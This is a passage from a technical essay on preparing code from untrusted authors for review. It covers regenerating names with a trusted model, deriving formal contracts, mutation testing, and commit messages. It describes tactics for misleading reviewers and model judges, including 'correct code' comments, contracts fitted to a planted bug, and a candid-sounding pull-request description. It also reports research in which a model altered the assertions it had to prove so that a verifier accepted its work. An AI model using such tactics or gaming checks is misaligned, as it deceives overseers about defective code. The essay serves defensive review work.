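The preparer can show the hidden names later, as Avidan and Feitelson did. The reviewer would first write down what `v1` and `v2` hold, perhaps "fresh" and "signed", and then look up the author's names in the table, which would match here. In the version that only checks whether a signature exists, the reviewer would write "has a signature" for `v2`, and the author's `is_signed` would look like a claim the code doesn't support.

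## Having a trusted model write new names and comments

Placeholders such as `v1` prevent an author from misleading a reviewer through names, but the reviewer then has to work out what every variable holds. In regeneration, a trusted model writes new names and comments from the stripped code, so the reviewer gets readable code in words the author didn't choose. Because the new names and comments can be wrong, they are useful only if the reviewer has something to compare them with.

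### The procedure

1. Strip the comments and docstrings, and replace the author's identifiers with placeholders.
2. Replace error messages and similar strings with labels such as `MSG_1`, unless the program acts on them. Otherwise the author could still reach the model through an error message.
3. Give the result to the trusted model and ask for a list, with a name for each placeholder and a description of each function.
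4. Use an ordinary program to insert the names and descriptions into the stripped code.
5. Parse the new file and confirm that it matches the stripped code apart from names and comments.
6. Label the new text as generated.

A preparer who takes back only a list of new names and comments avoids most of the errors models make when rewriting code, because the model never edits the logic. Asking for a tidied copy of the whole file would be simpler but riskier. *Can LLMs Recover Program Semantics?* (2025) cites findings that models rewriting code frequently produce versions that don't compile or no longer do the same thing. DeGPT, a tool that uses a language model to make decompiled code more readable, checks each edit and rejects any that changes the values the program computes.

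The program that inserts the list still has to catch a few mistakes. The model might suggest `result` for two variables in the same function, or `len`, which already has a meaning in Python. A generated comment might also contain an instruction to a tool, such as `# nosec`.

The label is for later readers as well as the reviewer. Without it, a programmer who reads the docstring a year later may think it states what the function *should* do, when the model only described what the function did.

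### What to show the model

The preparer could give the model the author's original prose, the requester's requirement, or only the code. The original prose might help the model choose better names, but it would also let the author influence what the model writes.

In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) measured how easily an author's words can sway a model. They used 200 programming problems in each of five languages, with one correct and one incorrect human-written solution for each problem. After removing all the comments, they asked six language models to judge whether each solution was correct. They then repeated the test with small changes that did not affect how the programs worked. One change added the comment "correct code", another added a comment implying that an expert had written the program, and a third replaced the variable names with 24 random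 letters.

This table shows how often four of the models accepted incorrect Python solutions:

| Judge | Unchanged | "Correct code" | Claim of expertise | Random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.9% | 49.0% | 39.2% | 44.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36.5% | 48.2% | 39.8% | 48.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.3% | 34.7% | 18.7% | 31.0% |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 16.5% | 41.9% | 16.5% | 18.1% |

The bare claim of correctness did far more harm than the claim of expertise, which hardly affected these judges. Part of the rise in accepted incorrect solutions came from the models becoming more lenient in general, since they also accepted more of the correct ones. But an untrusted author could still improve a defective program's chance of acceptance by adding two words.

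The effect of random names is odd, because they make code harder to read. When Moon and colleagues varied the length of random names for one model, single letters made the model slightly stricter, but names of two or more letters made it more lenient, and the leniency grew with length. Short placeholders are therefore safer than long ones if a model will read the renamed code.

Asking the model to write test cases before judging only partly helped. With this step, the "correct code" comment raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's acceptance of incorrect solutions by 6.7 percentage points instead of 11.7, but the model also became much worse at recognising correct solutions.

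All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and it is uncertain whether the strongest models of late 2026 are still so easily swayed. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) adapts similar cues, such as a comment that code "definitely handles edge cases", to comparisons between two pieces of code. One of its three judges has only 3 billion parameters, though, so it is a poor guide to the best current models. A preparer could test a particular model by adding the comment "correct code" to programs with known bugs. Withholding the comments is easier still, since they can't influence a model that never receives them.

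Names affect how models describe code as well as how they judge it. In an experiment by Shen and colleagues, models read a piece of code and chose between its real description and the description of an unrelated program. With the original names, GPT-4o-mini chose correctly 98.98% of the time. Replacing those names with placeholders didn't change its score, but replacing them with names from the unrelated program lowered it to 76.11%. LLaMA3 70B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 showed the same pattern. GPT-3.5-turbo, the weakest of the four, also lost some accuracy with placeholders. Neutral names therefore did little to mislead most of these models.

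If the model is given the requirement, such as "accept a token only if it carries our signature and is at most an hour old", it may repeat it as a description of the code, even if the code does something else. Moon and colleagues found a related effect when they added comments that misdescribed a program's task. GPT-4o accepted 60.5% of the correct Python solutions with these comments, down from 84.7%, even though it also had the real task. The requirement is more useful to the reviewer, who can compare it with a description that the model wrote without it.

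That leaves the code, including any neighbouring code the function needs. If the same author wrote the neighbouring code, a preparer should strip and rename that too. The reviewer's copy can keep the function's name, which the requester may have chosen, but the model's copy should probably use a placeholder. A name like `token_ok` could lead the model to describe an ordinary token check instead of what this function does.

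### Recovering lost names

Engineers have worked on a similar problem for years, because compiling a program usually discards its variable names. A *decompiler* turns the compiled program back into something like source code, but fills in placeholder names such as `v5` or `a1`. Researchers test naming tools on programs whose source code they have, so they can count how often a tool guesses the original name.

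The earliest tools used rules. *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (2026) describes DREAM, which names a variable after the way the program uses it. For example, if a program passes two variables to `strcpy`, a standard function that copies text, DREAM can name them after the source and the destination. Such names are easy to justify, but rules cover only the patterns someone thought of.

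Later tools learned from examples. JSNice suggests names for JavaScript in which a tool has shortened the originals to save space. Jaffe (2017) applied a machine translation method, which had performed about as well as JSNice, to decompiled C. In one example, the method proposed a reasonable-looking name for `v5`, a variable that the decompiler had created and that was not in the source code.

Some reported success rates are high. *DIRE* (2019) reports that its tool predicted the original variable name up to 74.3% of the time. *Augmenting Decompiler Output with Learned Variable Names and Types* (2021) reports that its tool, DIRTY, recovered the original name 66.4% of the time and the original data type 75.8% of the time, and that it outperformed earlier tools on a new collection of programs. But *Len or index or count, anything but v1* found that both tools generalise poorly to functions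 outside their training data, and a preparer will mostly work with new code.

To limit this problem, Queyrut, Schiavoni and colleagues (2026) collected 51 recent Java projects for *More Context, Mixed Results*, most of them too new to have been in the training data of two of the three language models they tested. They replaced the names of classes, methods and fields (the values an object stores) with short, meaningless ones. Even in the best setting, the models recovered the exact original name 16.42% of the time. They did best on fields, at up to 32.93%. These results aren't directly comparable with those for DIRE and DIRTY, which name variables in decompiled C.

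Models generally chose better names for a method when they were shown the class around it, but they did worse on longer methods. A preparer may get better names by supplying a function and its immediate surroundings than by supplying everything.

An exact match is also a stricter test than a reviewer needs. In one example from Queyrut and colleagues, a model wrote `logger` where the programmer had written `log`, and `getResource` for `getURL`. When the author is untrusted, the aim isn't to recover the author's names. If the author called a variable `is_signed` and the code only checks that a signature exists, `has_signature` would be the better name, but it would count as a failure in these experiments.

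### Describing code without its names

A function description has to cover more than a name does, and models write worse descriptions when the code's original names are missing. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) had four models summarise code before and after its names were replaced. GPT-4o scored the summaries from 0 to 100. On Python classes from the ClassEval benchmark, GPT-4o's own summaries fell from 87.3 to 58.7, the largest drop of the four. DeepSeek V3 had the smallest drop, from 87.7 to 76.7.

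One of the classes implemented Minesweeper. With the original names, GPT-4o recognised the game and explained how a player wins. Without those names, it described updates to a grid and additions to neighbouring cells line by line, but didn't work out what they were for.

Solutions to programming-competition problems were much less affected. GPT-4o's score fell only from 73.4 to 70.1, and models could still recognise, for example, a function that turns a text into a palindrome. Competition programs tend to have short, generic names anyway, and the algorithm itself shows what the program does. *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance* (2026) found a similarly modest loss when models had to recognise known algorithms. The share of real examples they found fell by 4 to 5 percentage points when names were random. The paper suggests that removing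 names can also prevent false matches, such as a method called "sort" that doesn't use the sorting algorithm the model is looking for.

Business software is more like Minesweeper than a palindrome, since its purpose depends on facts outside the code. Names depend on such facts too. *Symbol Preference Aware Generative Models for Recovering Variable Names from Stripped Binary* (2023) describes a variable that a decompiler called `n`, a name that could fit any length or count. Its name in the source code was `ip_hdrlen`, meaning the length of an internet packet's header.

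A literal description may be good enough for a review, because the reviewer can get the purpose from whoever asked for the code and mainly needs the model to state what the code does. For example, "Returns true if either check succeeds" is a dull summary of `token_ok`, but it would show the reviewer the bug.

Literal comments on every line are less useful, because they restate what the reviewer can already see. A reasonable default is one description per function and new names for the local variables. The description should specify exactly how the conditions combine, since incomplete comments caused the clearest harm in the postcondition experiment.

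### Whether the new names help readers

In *A Human Study of Automatically Generated Decompiler Annotations*, Yang, Grandel and colleagues gave 40 people with reverse-engineering experience, 30 of them students, four decompiled functions and asked two questions about each. Participants saw each function either as plain decompiler output or with names and types from DIRTY. The researchers found no significant difference in how many questions people answered correctly or how long they took. Participants still preferred DIRTY's variable names.

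These averages hide one serious failure, on a function called `postorder` that visits every item in a tree-shaped data structure and calls another function on each. Participants had to say which of its three inputs was the tree, which was the function to call, and which held extra information. DIRTY had produced sensible labels for a tree and a function, but attached the function label to the wrong input. Almost everyone who saw the plain code answered correctly, while nearly half of those who saw DIRTY's labels answered incorrectly (p = 0.011).

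A line in the body of `postorder` showed which input the function called. Participants who read that line noticed that it contradicted the labels, and one explained, "I ignored the types and looked at the use." Those who answered wrongly had mostly relied on the labels. Across the study, people who made mistakes with DIRTY's version rated its types as more helpful than people who answered correctly did.

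DIRTY is older and weaker than current language models. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment with a general-purpose language model that could rename functions and variables, summarise functions, look for vulnerabilities and answer questions. Each of 24 novices and 24 experts analysed two programs, one with the model's help and one without. The researchers divided each participant's score for understanding a program by the time taken. With the model's help, the novices' rate rose from 0.04 to 0.07 points per minute (about 98% before rounding), which brought them level with the experts. The experts' rate did not change significantly.

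It is unclear how much the names and comments helped the novices. Participants who wrote more names, types and comments themselves tended to understand the programs better, but those for whom the model wrote more did not. Participants did best when they used the model's output as a starting point. For example, those who asked for a summary and then named the function themselves tended to understand it faster. This is only a correlation, and may arise because people are more likely to name a function they already understand. Still, it would be easy to leave some placeholders in the code, give the reviewer the model's description, and let the reviewer choose the names.

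The model was better at recognising standard algorithms than at understanding new code:

| Functions | Model's names correct | People's names correct |
|---|---|---|
| 13 that implement known algorithms | 85% | 66% |
| 37 others | 57% | 65% |

Basque and colleagues call the first difference significant but give a p-value of 0.4, possibly a typo for 0.04. The second difference was not significant. Experts with access to the model spent less time on several standard algorithms but much longer on two custom ones.

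Asking the model to find vulnerabilities did the most harm. Three participants reported a nonexistent buffer overflow, a common security flaw, after the model suggested it. People who used this feature more tended to understand the programs less well. A preparer should therefore ask the trusted model to describe the code without judging whether it is safe. A generated comment such as "safely validates the token" would bring back the kind of reassurance that stripping removed.

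### Fluent mistakes

A model may also base a name or description on the code's resemblance to something familiar, without following what the code does. For example, a model that recognises a login check may describe how login checks usually work. This is a serious problem for a reviewer, because a bug is often a small departure from a familiar pattern, and the description may leave it out.

Asjad (2026), in *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*, looked for signs of this in Claude Sonnet 5. He wrote 20 new, unpublished functions, which the model couldn't have seen in training. He compiled and decompiled them, and had the model add names, types and comments. He then gave it damaged versions, in which a program had replaced each occurrence of a placeholder name with a randomly chosen placeholder. A loop counter might have one name at the start of the loop and another at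 the end, so nobody could trace a value through the code.

Damaging the input hardly changed how close the model's names were to the originals. The average similarity changed by 0.001 (95% confidence interval −0.026 to 0.026), and a second model from another company gave similar results. Another language model judged the output to be about as readable as before, so a reader would have had no warning that the names came from nonsensical input.

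The study is small, and none of its registered hypotheses was confirmed. The damaged code kept its operations and the shape of its loops, so a model could legitimately have guessed some names from those. Asjad estimates that the experiment could have missed any effect below 0.056, which is large given that even with undamaged code the names beat chance by only 0.072. The result therefore shows that good-looking names are weak evidence that a model traced how values moved through the program, but it doesn't prove that the models ignored this.

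A preparer can run a similar check on a single function. For `token_ok`, they could change `or` to `and` in a scratch copy, ask for a new description in a fresh session, and compare it with the first. If the description stays the same, the model isn't describing the changed line. Nobody seems to have measured how many errors this would catch, but it needs only one more request for each change.

Another option is to have several models write the names and comments. If one writes "recent and signed" and another writes "recent or signed", the reviewer knows to check that condition in the code. Agreement is less informative, because models trained on similar code may expect the same familiar pattern, and both of Asjad's models had the same weakness.

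### `token_ok` with a generated docstring

Suppose the trusted model receives `token_ok` without the author's comments and with neutral names, and describes it accurately. After the preparer's program has inserted the new text, the reviewer sees:

```python
def token_ok(token, now, max_age=3600):
    """Generated: true if the token is recent or signed."""
    is_recent = 0 <= now - token.issued_at <= max_age
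    signature_ok = verify_signature(token)
    return is_recent or signature_ok
```

The code reads as smoothly as the original but still contains the bug. The docstring makes the bug look deliberate. A reviewer who treats the docstring as a statement of intent will see that it matches the code and approve the function.

The docstring becomes useful next to the other descriptions of the same function:

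| Source | Description |
|---|---|
| The company's requirement | Accept a token only if it carries our signature and is at most an hour old |
| The author's docstring | Accept only tokens that are signed and unexpired |
| The generated docstring | True if the token is recent or signed |

The requirement is that both conditions hold, but according to the generated docstring, one is enough. The reviewer can find this conflict by comparing two sentences and trace it to the `or` in the last line. They can then call the function with a fresh, unsigned token to see whether the code or the generated docstring is wrong.

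If nobody has written down the requirement, the author's docstring can partly take its place. It also conflicts with the generated docstring, so either the author or the model has misdescribed the code. The preparer can keep the author's prose out of the reviewer's copy and still use it for this comparison. The iComment tool found bugs in ordinary software through similar contradictions between comments and code. Generating a new docstring makes such contradictions easier to find, because both descriptions are in English.

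When there are thousands of functions, software could compare the two docstrings for each one. A language model doing the comparison would have to read the author's prose, so the author might be able to sway it. The preparer can limit the damage by letting the model flag functions for human attention but never approve them. Then, if the author's wording does sway the model, the reviewer is no worse off than without the comparison.

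Comparing the old prose with the new can't catch every defect. If the author's docstring also said "or", the reviewer could find the mistake only by checking the requirement. The same is true if an untrusted author who expects the comparison writes something vague, such as "checks whether a token is acceptable", which doesn't contradict the "or" in the generated docstring.

The comparison also fails if the model's description contains the same false claim as the author's. Someone who knows that a model will describe the code could make a defective function look as conventional as possible, hoping the model will describe the conventional version. If all three descriptions of `token_ok` were "signed and recent", the reviewer would find no conflict and would still have to read the last line or try the unsigned token to find the defect.

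## Turning documentation into types, contracts and specifications

A trusted model's description of `token_ok` is still English, so somebody has to decide whether it matches the requirement. If the preparer or the requester writes the requirement as a formal condition, a machine can check the code against it. The reviewer then must check that the condition is the right one, but doesn't have to trust anyone's description of the code.

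### From sentences to checks

Many sentences in ordinary documentation have a formal equivalent:

| Sentence | Formal version | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| The age limit is a whole number | `max_age: int` | Type |
| The age limit can't be negative | `max_age >= 0` when the function starts | Precondition |
| The result is never longer than the text | `len(result) <= len(text)` when it returns | Postcondition |
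| An account is never overdrawn | `balance >= 0` before and after every operation | Invariant |
| Sorting [3, 1, 2] gives [1, 2, 3] | `assert sort([3, 1, 2]) == [1, 2, 3]` | Executable example |

A full specification has enough of these conditions to settle what counts as a right result for every permitted input.

Preconditions and postconditions date back to a 1969 paper by C.A.R. Hoare, according to *Engaging Millennials into Learning Formal Methods* (2018). Bertrand Meyer later built them into the programming language Eiffel and called the approach *design by contract*. The caller must meet the precondition, and in return the function guarantees the postcondition. If a precondition check fails, the caller is at fault, and if a postcondition check fails, the function is.

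Here is one precondition, that nobody may withdraw more than the balance, in four notations:

```
Eiffel           require amount <= balance
JML              //@ requires amount <= balance;
Dafny            requires amount <= balance
Liquid Haskell   amount:{v:Int | v <= balance}
```

JML, the Java Modeling Language, adds contracts to Java. Programmers write them inside comments that begin with `//@` or `/*@`, according to *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?* (2025), so a preparer who strips every comment from a Java file also deletes its contracts. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) reports that Amazon has used Dafny to verify authorization logic for its cloud services. The last line is a *refinement type*, an ordinary type narrowed by a condition. Here `amount` must be an integer no larger than `balance`. Liquid Haskell checks such types in Haskell programs.

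Lahiri compares several ways a machine can check a contract. Tests check it on inputs that somebody chose. Run-time checks apply it to every call once the program is in use, but they slow the program down and find a violation only when it happens. A proof covers all possible inputs before the program runs, but it needs a more detailed specification and better tools. Eiffel checks contracts at run time, Dafny and Liquid Haskell prove them, and JML has tools for both.

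### A contract for `token_ok`

The web service should accept a token exactly when it carries a valid signature and is at most `max_age` seconds old. Turning this sentence into a formula forces the preparer to ask the company about tokens dated in the future, which are literally "at most an hour old" but which the author's `0 <=` rejects. Suppose the company wants to reject them too. In Dafny, with the result of the signature check as an input, the function and its contract become:

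```dafny
method TokenOk(signed: bool, issuedAt: int, now: int, maxAge: int)
  returns (ok: bool)
  ensures ok <==> (signed && 0 <= now - issuedAt <= maxAge)
{
  var isFresh := 0 <= now - issuedAt <= maxAge;
  ok := isFresh || signed;
}
```

The line that begins with `ensures` is the postcondition. In Dafny, `<==>` means "exactly when", `&&` means "and", and `||` means "or". Dafny will report that it can't prove the postcondition, and this input shows why:

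| `signed` | `issuedAt` | `now` | `maxAge` | Function returns | Contract requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| false | 0 | 0 | 3600 | true | false |

This is the fresh, unsigned token from the first section. A checker might instead return an expired token with a valid signature, since that also breaks the contract. If someone changes `||` to `&&`, the proof succeeds. The names and comments the author chose don't affect any of these results.

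A Python assertion could check the same condition at run time. It would raise an error the first time somebody presented a fresh, unsigned token and keep that person out, but the company would learn of the bug only after deploying the code. Python also skips assertions when run with the `-O` option.

The proof assumes `signed`, so it doesn't show that `verify_signature` works. That function needs its own contract, and a term in that contract could have a name that implies a stronger property than its definition states.

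### Types in place of documentation

Types are the most widely used of these checks, but the common ones express little. If `token_ok` is declared to return a `bool`, it passes the check whether it uses `and` or `or`. More specific types can rule out more mistakes. For example, if only `verify_signature` can create a value of type `SignedToken`, and the function granting access accepts only that type, an unsigned token can't reach that function, whatever the author calls the variables. In Python this depends on a separate type checker, which an author can silence with `cast` or a `# type: ignore` comment, so the preparer needs to search for both.

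Experiments suggest that types can replace some documentation for people writing code. In *An Empirical Study of the Influence of Static Type Systems on the Usability of Undocumented Software* (2012), Mayer, Hanenberg and colleagues had 27 people program with an undocumented library, both with and without static types (types that a compiler checks before the program runs). Types made some tasks faster and others slower. In *How Do API Documentation and Static Typing Affect API Usability?* (2014), Endrikat, Hanenberg and colleagues found that static types helped more when programmers also had documentation, which suggests that the two work better together than either alone. Neither experiment tested reviewers looking for defects.

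### Deriving contracts from prose

Writing contracts by hand is slow, so researchers have built tools that extract them from existing documentation. Jdoctor does this for Javadoc, the structured comments that Java programmers write above their methods. In examples from *Automated Test Generation from Program Documentation Encoded in Code Comments* (2025), Jdoctor turns "an int, must be positive", the description of a parameter called `limit`, into the precondition `limit > 0`. It turns "false if the drawer already contains the gift, true otherwise" into two postconditions, one for each result.

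Jdoctor can express "already contains the gift" by finding a method in the program whose name matches those words. An untrusted author could exploit this by writing a method called `contains` that does something else. Renaming the author's methods first would remove the risk, but Jdoctor could then no longer find a match.

Language models can handle freer wording. Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, had GPT-4 and two other models write postconditions for 164 Python exercises. They counted a postcondition as correct if the reference solution never violated it in testing, with an average of 775 tests per exercise. They then measured how many faulty programs the correct postconditions caught. GPT-4 had these results when it saw only the docstring:

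| What the researchers asked for | Correct postconditions | Faulty programs caught by a correct one, on average |
|---|---|---|
| The whole behaviour | 63% | 85% |
| One aspect of it | 77% | 52% |

Modest contracts are therefore more often correct, but miss more bugs. How many bugs a contract catches also depends on the kind of condition it uses. Conditions on the type of the result were the most common in a sample of 900, but caught only 27% of the faulty programs on average. Conditions that equated part of the result with a formula caught 89%.

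Showing the models the reference solution did not significantly change how many postconditions were correct. This suggests that a preparer can leave the code out, which is useful because a model given defective code may write a contract that describes the defect.

The researchers also tried 525 historical bugs from large Java projects, and the models' postconditions caught 64 of them. One bug was in a method that wraps text. According to its Javadoc, the `width` parameter was the number of characters to display per line. GPT-4 turned this into a condition that no line be longer than `width`, which the faulty code violated. At most 39% of GPT-4's postconditions for these projects were correct, so most would have raised false alarms or failed to compile.

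Newer models still struggle with real code. *POSTCONDBENCH* (Zhang and Zhai, 2026) collected 420 Python and Java methods from 121 open-source projects and planted an average of more than 20 bugs in each method. It counted a set of postconditions as complete if the original method satisfied it in testing and every planted bug violated it. GPT-5 did best on this measure, but it wrote complete sets at most 17% of the time for Python and 43% for Java. Stronger models have appeared since, but a preparer should still expect many derived contracts to be correct but incomplete.

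### Comparing code, docstring and contract

Once a function has a docstring and a contract, a tool can test whether they agree with each other and with the code. *Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) runs six checks, one for each direction between each pair. In one, Dafny tries to prove that the code satisfies the contract. In the other five, GPT-4 reconstructs one of the three texts from another alone, and Clover compares the reconstruction with the original. It uses Dafny to compare contracts, sample inputs to compare programs, and GPT-4 to compare docstrings. A submission has to pass all six.

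The researchers tested Clover on 60 textbook programs in Dafny and on four defective versions of each. Dafny alone would have accepted all 240 defective versions, because each changed the docstring, the contract or both, and any changed code still satisfied its contract. Clover rejected every one. It accepted 45 of the 60 correct programs (75%) when GPT-4 had one attempt at each check, and 52 (87%) when it had ten. Clover also found six faulty programs in a collection handwritten by other researchers.

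Much of this success came from comparing contracts formally. In one set of 60 defective versions, the researchers had only weakened the contract. When GPT-4 wrote a new contract from the docstring and Dafny compared it with the weakened one, this check alone rejected all 60. When GPT-4 instead described the weakened contract in English and compared the description with the docstring, that check rejected only 13, partly because a program passed if any one of ten attempts succeeded. Sun and colleagues explain that GPT-4 also often failed to notice when a docstring left something out. Programmers judging postconditions had similar trouble with incomplete comments.

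An untrusted author can easily get around Clover by changing the code, docstring and contract so that they still agree, a case the researchers left out. If the docstring of `token_ok` were "Accept any token that is signed or unexpired" and the contract also used "or", all six checks should pass. Clover is therefore more useful if the preparer replaces the author's docstring with the company's requirement.

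A newer tool compares a contract with the requirement directly. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, have one model translate the contract into English without seeing the requirement, and a second model compare the translation with the requirement. One of their examples is a function that should remove the first element of a list. Its contract looks reasonable:

```dafny
ensures a[0..a.Length - 1] == c[..]
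```

The first model described the result `c` as everything in `a` except the *last* element, and the second reported the conflict. In tests on 362 Dafny contracts, claimcheck caught 94.5% of the mismatched ones and accepted 91.7% of the faithful ones, an average of 93.1%. A single model given the requirement and the contract together averaged 84.0%. Claimcheck did up to 3 points worse, depending on the language, when the model describing the code was also given the requirement, which supports the advice to withhold it.

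Claimcheck did slightly worse when the second model could also see the contract, and its advantage then nearly disappeared with the strongest judge the researchers tried. The researchers also left the method's name (`remove_front` in the example) visible to the translating model, which a preparer should avoid when the author is untrusted.

### AI-written code that comes with a proof

AI systems have become good at proving that code meets a contract. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) reports verifying 725 of the 782 programs (92.7%) in the DafnyBench benchmark. But DafnyBench supplies both the program and the specification, as *P³* (2026) points out, so the AI system only has to fill in the hints that the verifier needs. The score measures how often the system can finish a proof, not whether the specifications are good. Other benchmarks, such as Verina and Clever, require systems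 to produce the specification, code and proof together.

Specifications can contain errors that the proofs don't reveal. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) reports a manual inspection of a small random sample of successful results. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations from an earlier source. When a Dafny specification was weak enough to allow a trivial program, the models wrote one.

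*Verus-SpecGym* (2026) describes a specification from GPT-5.3-Codex that was too weak. The task required pairs of numbers with no common factor above 1, but the specification only checked that the two numbers weren't both even, so it would accept 3 and 6, which are both divisible by 3. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) reports better results on other tasks. Of the 188 specifications that a system called LeetProof wrote, 150 were logically equivalent to the reference versions, and researchers judged only 3 to be inconsistent with the problem. Many of the others differed because the reference was faulty or the problem was ambiguous.

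An AI system can also make a proof succeed by changing what it has to prove. *LiveFMBench* (2026) shows a model altering the assertions it had been given and the verifier then accepting the result. Legitimate Dafny features could be misused to similar effect, such as `assume`, which tells the verifier to accept a statement without proof. A preparer should therefore insert the requester's contract into the submission mechanically, search for such features, and rerun the verifier.

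In a few fields, people can write the whole specification and let software produce the code. Lahiri describes 3DGen, in which AI agents translate English standards for network messages into a specialised formal language. A verified compiler then generates the program that reads the messages. 3DGen has done this for 20 standard formats. A reviewer then has much less to read, but still has to compare the formal version with the English standard.

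### Contracts that prove too little

Suppose the untrusted author writes the contract for `token_ok` as well as the code. Dafny could accept the faulty function for several reasons.

The contract might be true whatever the code does. "The function returns true or false" is an obvious example, but models write subtler ones. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) quotes `assert len(intervals) >= 0`, which can't fail because no list has a negative length. An impossible precondition has the same effect. If the contract requires `maxAge` to be both above and below zero, no input satisfies it, and Dafny can prove anything about the function.

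The contract might also cover only half of the behaviour. "If a token is signed and fresh, the function accepts it" sounds like the requirement, but the version with `or` satisfies it, because that version's only errors are accepting tokens it should reject, and this contract doesn't cover those tokens. The other half, "if the function accepts a token, the token is signed and fresh", would expose the bug, but a function that rejects every token would satisfy it. The `<==>` in the Dafny contract requires both halves.

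Experts have left such gaps in real systems. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study of IronFleet, a distributed system verified in Dafny. IronFleet's specification didn't require the system to carry out each request exactly once. When the code that discards duplicate requests was switched off in that study, the broken system still passed verification.

Finally, the author might write a contract that matches the code exactly: "The function accepts a token exactly when it is signed or fresh." Dafny would prove this, and a reviewer would see a detailed contract and a successful verification. Anyone who knows the requirement should notice the problem when reading the contract, but reading isn't reliable either, since programmers recognised only 49.0% of incorrect postconditions in the experiment described earlier.

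### Planting bugs to test a contract

Mutation testing measures how much a contract rules out. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small change (*mutants*), and runs the verifier on them. If a mutant still verifies, the contract may be too weak to rule out that change.

Here are five mutants of the last line of `token_ok`: use `and`, return only the freshness test, return only the signature test, always return true, and always return false. The author's three contracts catch different numbers of them:

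| Contract | Mutants caught |
|---|---|
| Returns true or false | 0 of 5 |
| Accepts every token that is signed and fresh | 1 of 5 |
| Accepts exactly the tokens that are signed or fresh | 5 of 5 |

The first two scores would show a preparer that something is missing. The third contract gets a perfect score, although it is wrong, and one of the "bugs" it catches is the correct program. Mutation testing measures how closely a contract fits the submitted code, so it is good at finding empty or incomplete contracts but can't find one that an author has fitted to a defect.

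Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025), in *MutDafny*, applied the method to 794 Dafny programs. On average, the specifications caught 82% of the mutants. The researchers then spent eight hours examining 284 survivors from 24 files:

| Why the mutant survived | Number |
|---|---|
| The specification was too weak | 77 |
| The mutant behaved exactly like the original | 157 |
| Unclear | 50 |

The 77 came from five weak specifications. One was for a function that inserts a value into a search tree. The specification required the result to be a valid search tree but not to contain the new value, so a function that did nothing would have passed. More than half of the survivors were harmless, so a preparer who tests a large program this way will waste much of the time spent on them.

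DafnyCert, which Silva and colleagues built on top of MutDafny, reduces this work by requiring a proof that the contract is strong or a proof that it is weak. A feasible contract is *strong* if it allows exactly one output for each permitted input, and *weak* if it allows more than one for some permitted input.

DafnyCert shows that a contract is strong by using Dafny to prove, from the contract alone, that two calls with the same input return equal results. It shows that a contract is weak by finding a mutant that also satisfies the contract, and an input on which the mutant and the original give different results.

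In one example, a function calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder. Its contract, labeled "strong" in the benchmark, requires only that the answer not be negative. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original function returns 462, but a mutant that always returns 0 also satisfies the contract.

Of the 3,910 Dafny methods in the study, 3,323 (85%) had weak contracts. The existing labels were wrong for 16.3% of the methods, including some that people had labelled by hand. A weak contract allows more than one result for the same input, which can be correct, as when a route planner may return any of several equally short routes. A contract can also be strong but wrong. "Signed or fresh" is wrong but counts as strong because it gives exactly one answer for every token.

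To catch a contract like that, the preparer needs information from somebody other than the author, but one example can be enough. Lahiri describes a way to test a contract against known inputs and outputs before any code exists. The contract should accept each correct output and reject it when it is changed to an incorrect one. If the company says that the service must refuse a fresh, unsigned token, the correct output for that token is "false". The author's contract requires "true", so it fails the test.

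*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) reports that this kind of test works on model-written contracts. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote contracts for 110 Dafny programs. In one case the verifier accepted three versions, and the existing tests exposed two of them as wrong.

### What has no formal counterpart

*Analyzing Code Comments to Boost Program Comprehension* (2019) sorts comments into categories that include preconditions, postconditions and instructions to whoever maintains the code. The first two often translate into contracts, though not always. An instruction such as "TODO: remove this after the migration" doesn't, because it concerns what people should do later. Several other kinds of prose also lack a formal version:

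| Prose | What a machine can check | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale: "One hour, because users complained about shorter limits" | That the limit is 3,600 seconds | Why it is |
| Trade-off: "Slower than the alternative, but easier to audit" | The speed of each version on chosen inputs | Whether the choice was sensible |
| Performance advice: "Small upload parts slow the transfer down" | A time limit in a particular test | What to choose on another network |
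| Vague requirement: "Show a helpful error message" | That a message appears | Whether it helps |

Even when untrusted authors can no longer mislead reviewers about what the code does, they can still use this remaining prose to excuse it. For `token_ok`, the author might write, "Recent tokens don't need a signature, because checking one would slow down the login page." This presents the bug as a design decision, and a verifier can't check whether that decision is a good one. But if the company wrote the contract, the proof still fails, so the author has to persuade the company to change its requirement instead of persuading the reviewer to overlook the `or`.

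## Handling commit messages and pull-request descriptions

An author who can't use a comment to defend the `or` in `token_ok` can still defend it in a commit message or pull-request description. Programmers save their work as *commits*, sets of changes that each have a short message. To propose adding commits to a project, they open a *pull request*, which has a title and a description. If a reviewer approves it, somebody *merges* the changes into the project's code. Apart from a few tools that read commit messages, no software depends on these texts, so a preparer can hide them more easily than names or error messages. But reviewers often read them before any code, so they can influence how reviewers read the code itself.

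Suppose the author of `token_ok` sends it with this description:

> **Make login tokens expire.** Until now, a signed token never expired. `token_ok` now accepts only tokens that are signed and at most an hour old. The new tests cover both checks, and `verify_signature` hasn't changed. Please look closely at the clock handling, which I'm unsure about.

The false claim about what the function accepts sits between statements that are true or hard to fault. The last sentence sounds candid, but it directs the reviewer to the freshness test, which works, and away from the line with the bug.

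### What a reviewer gets from them

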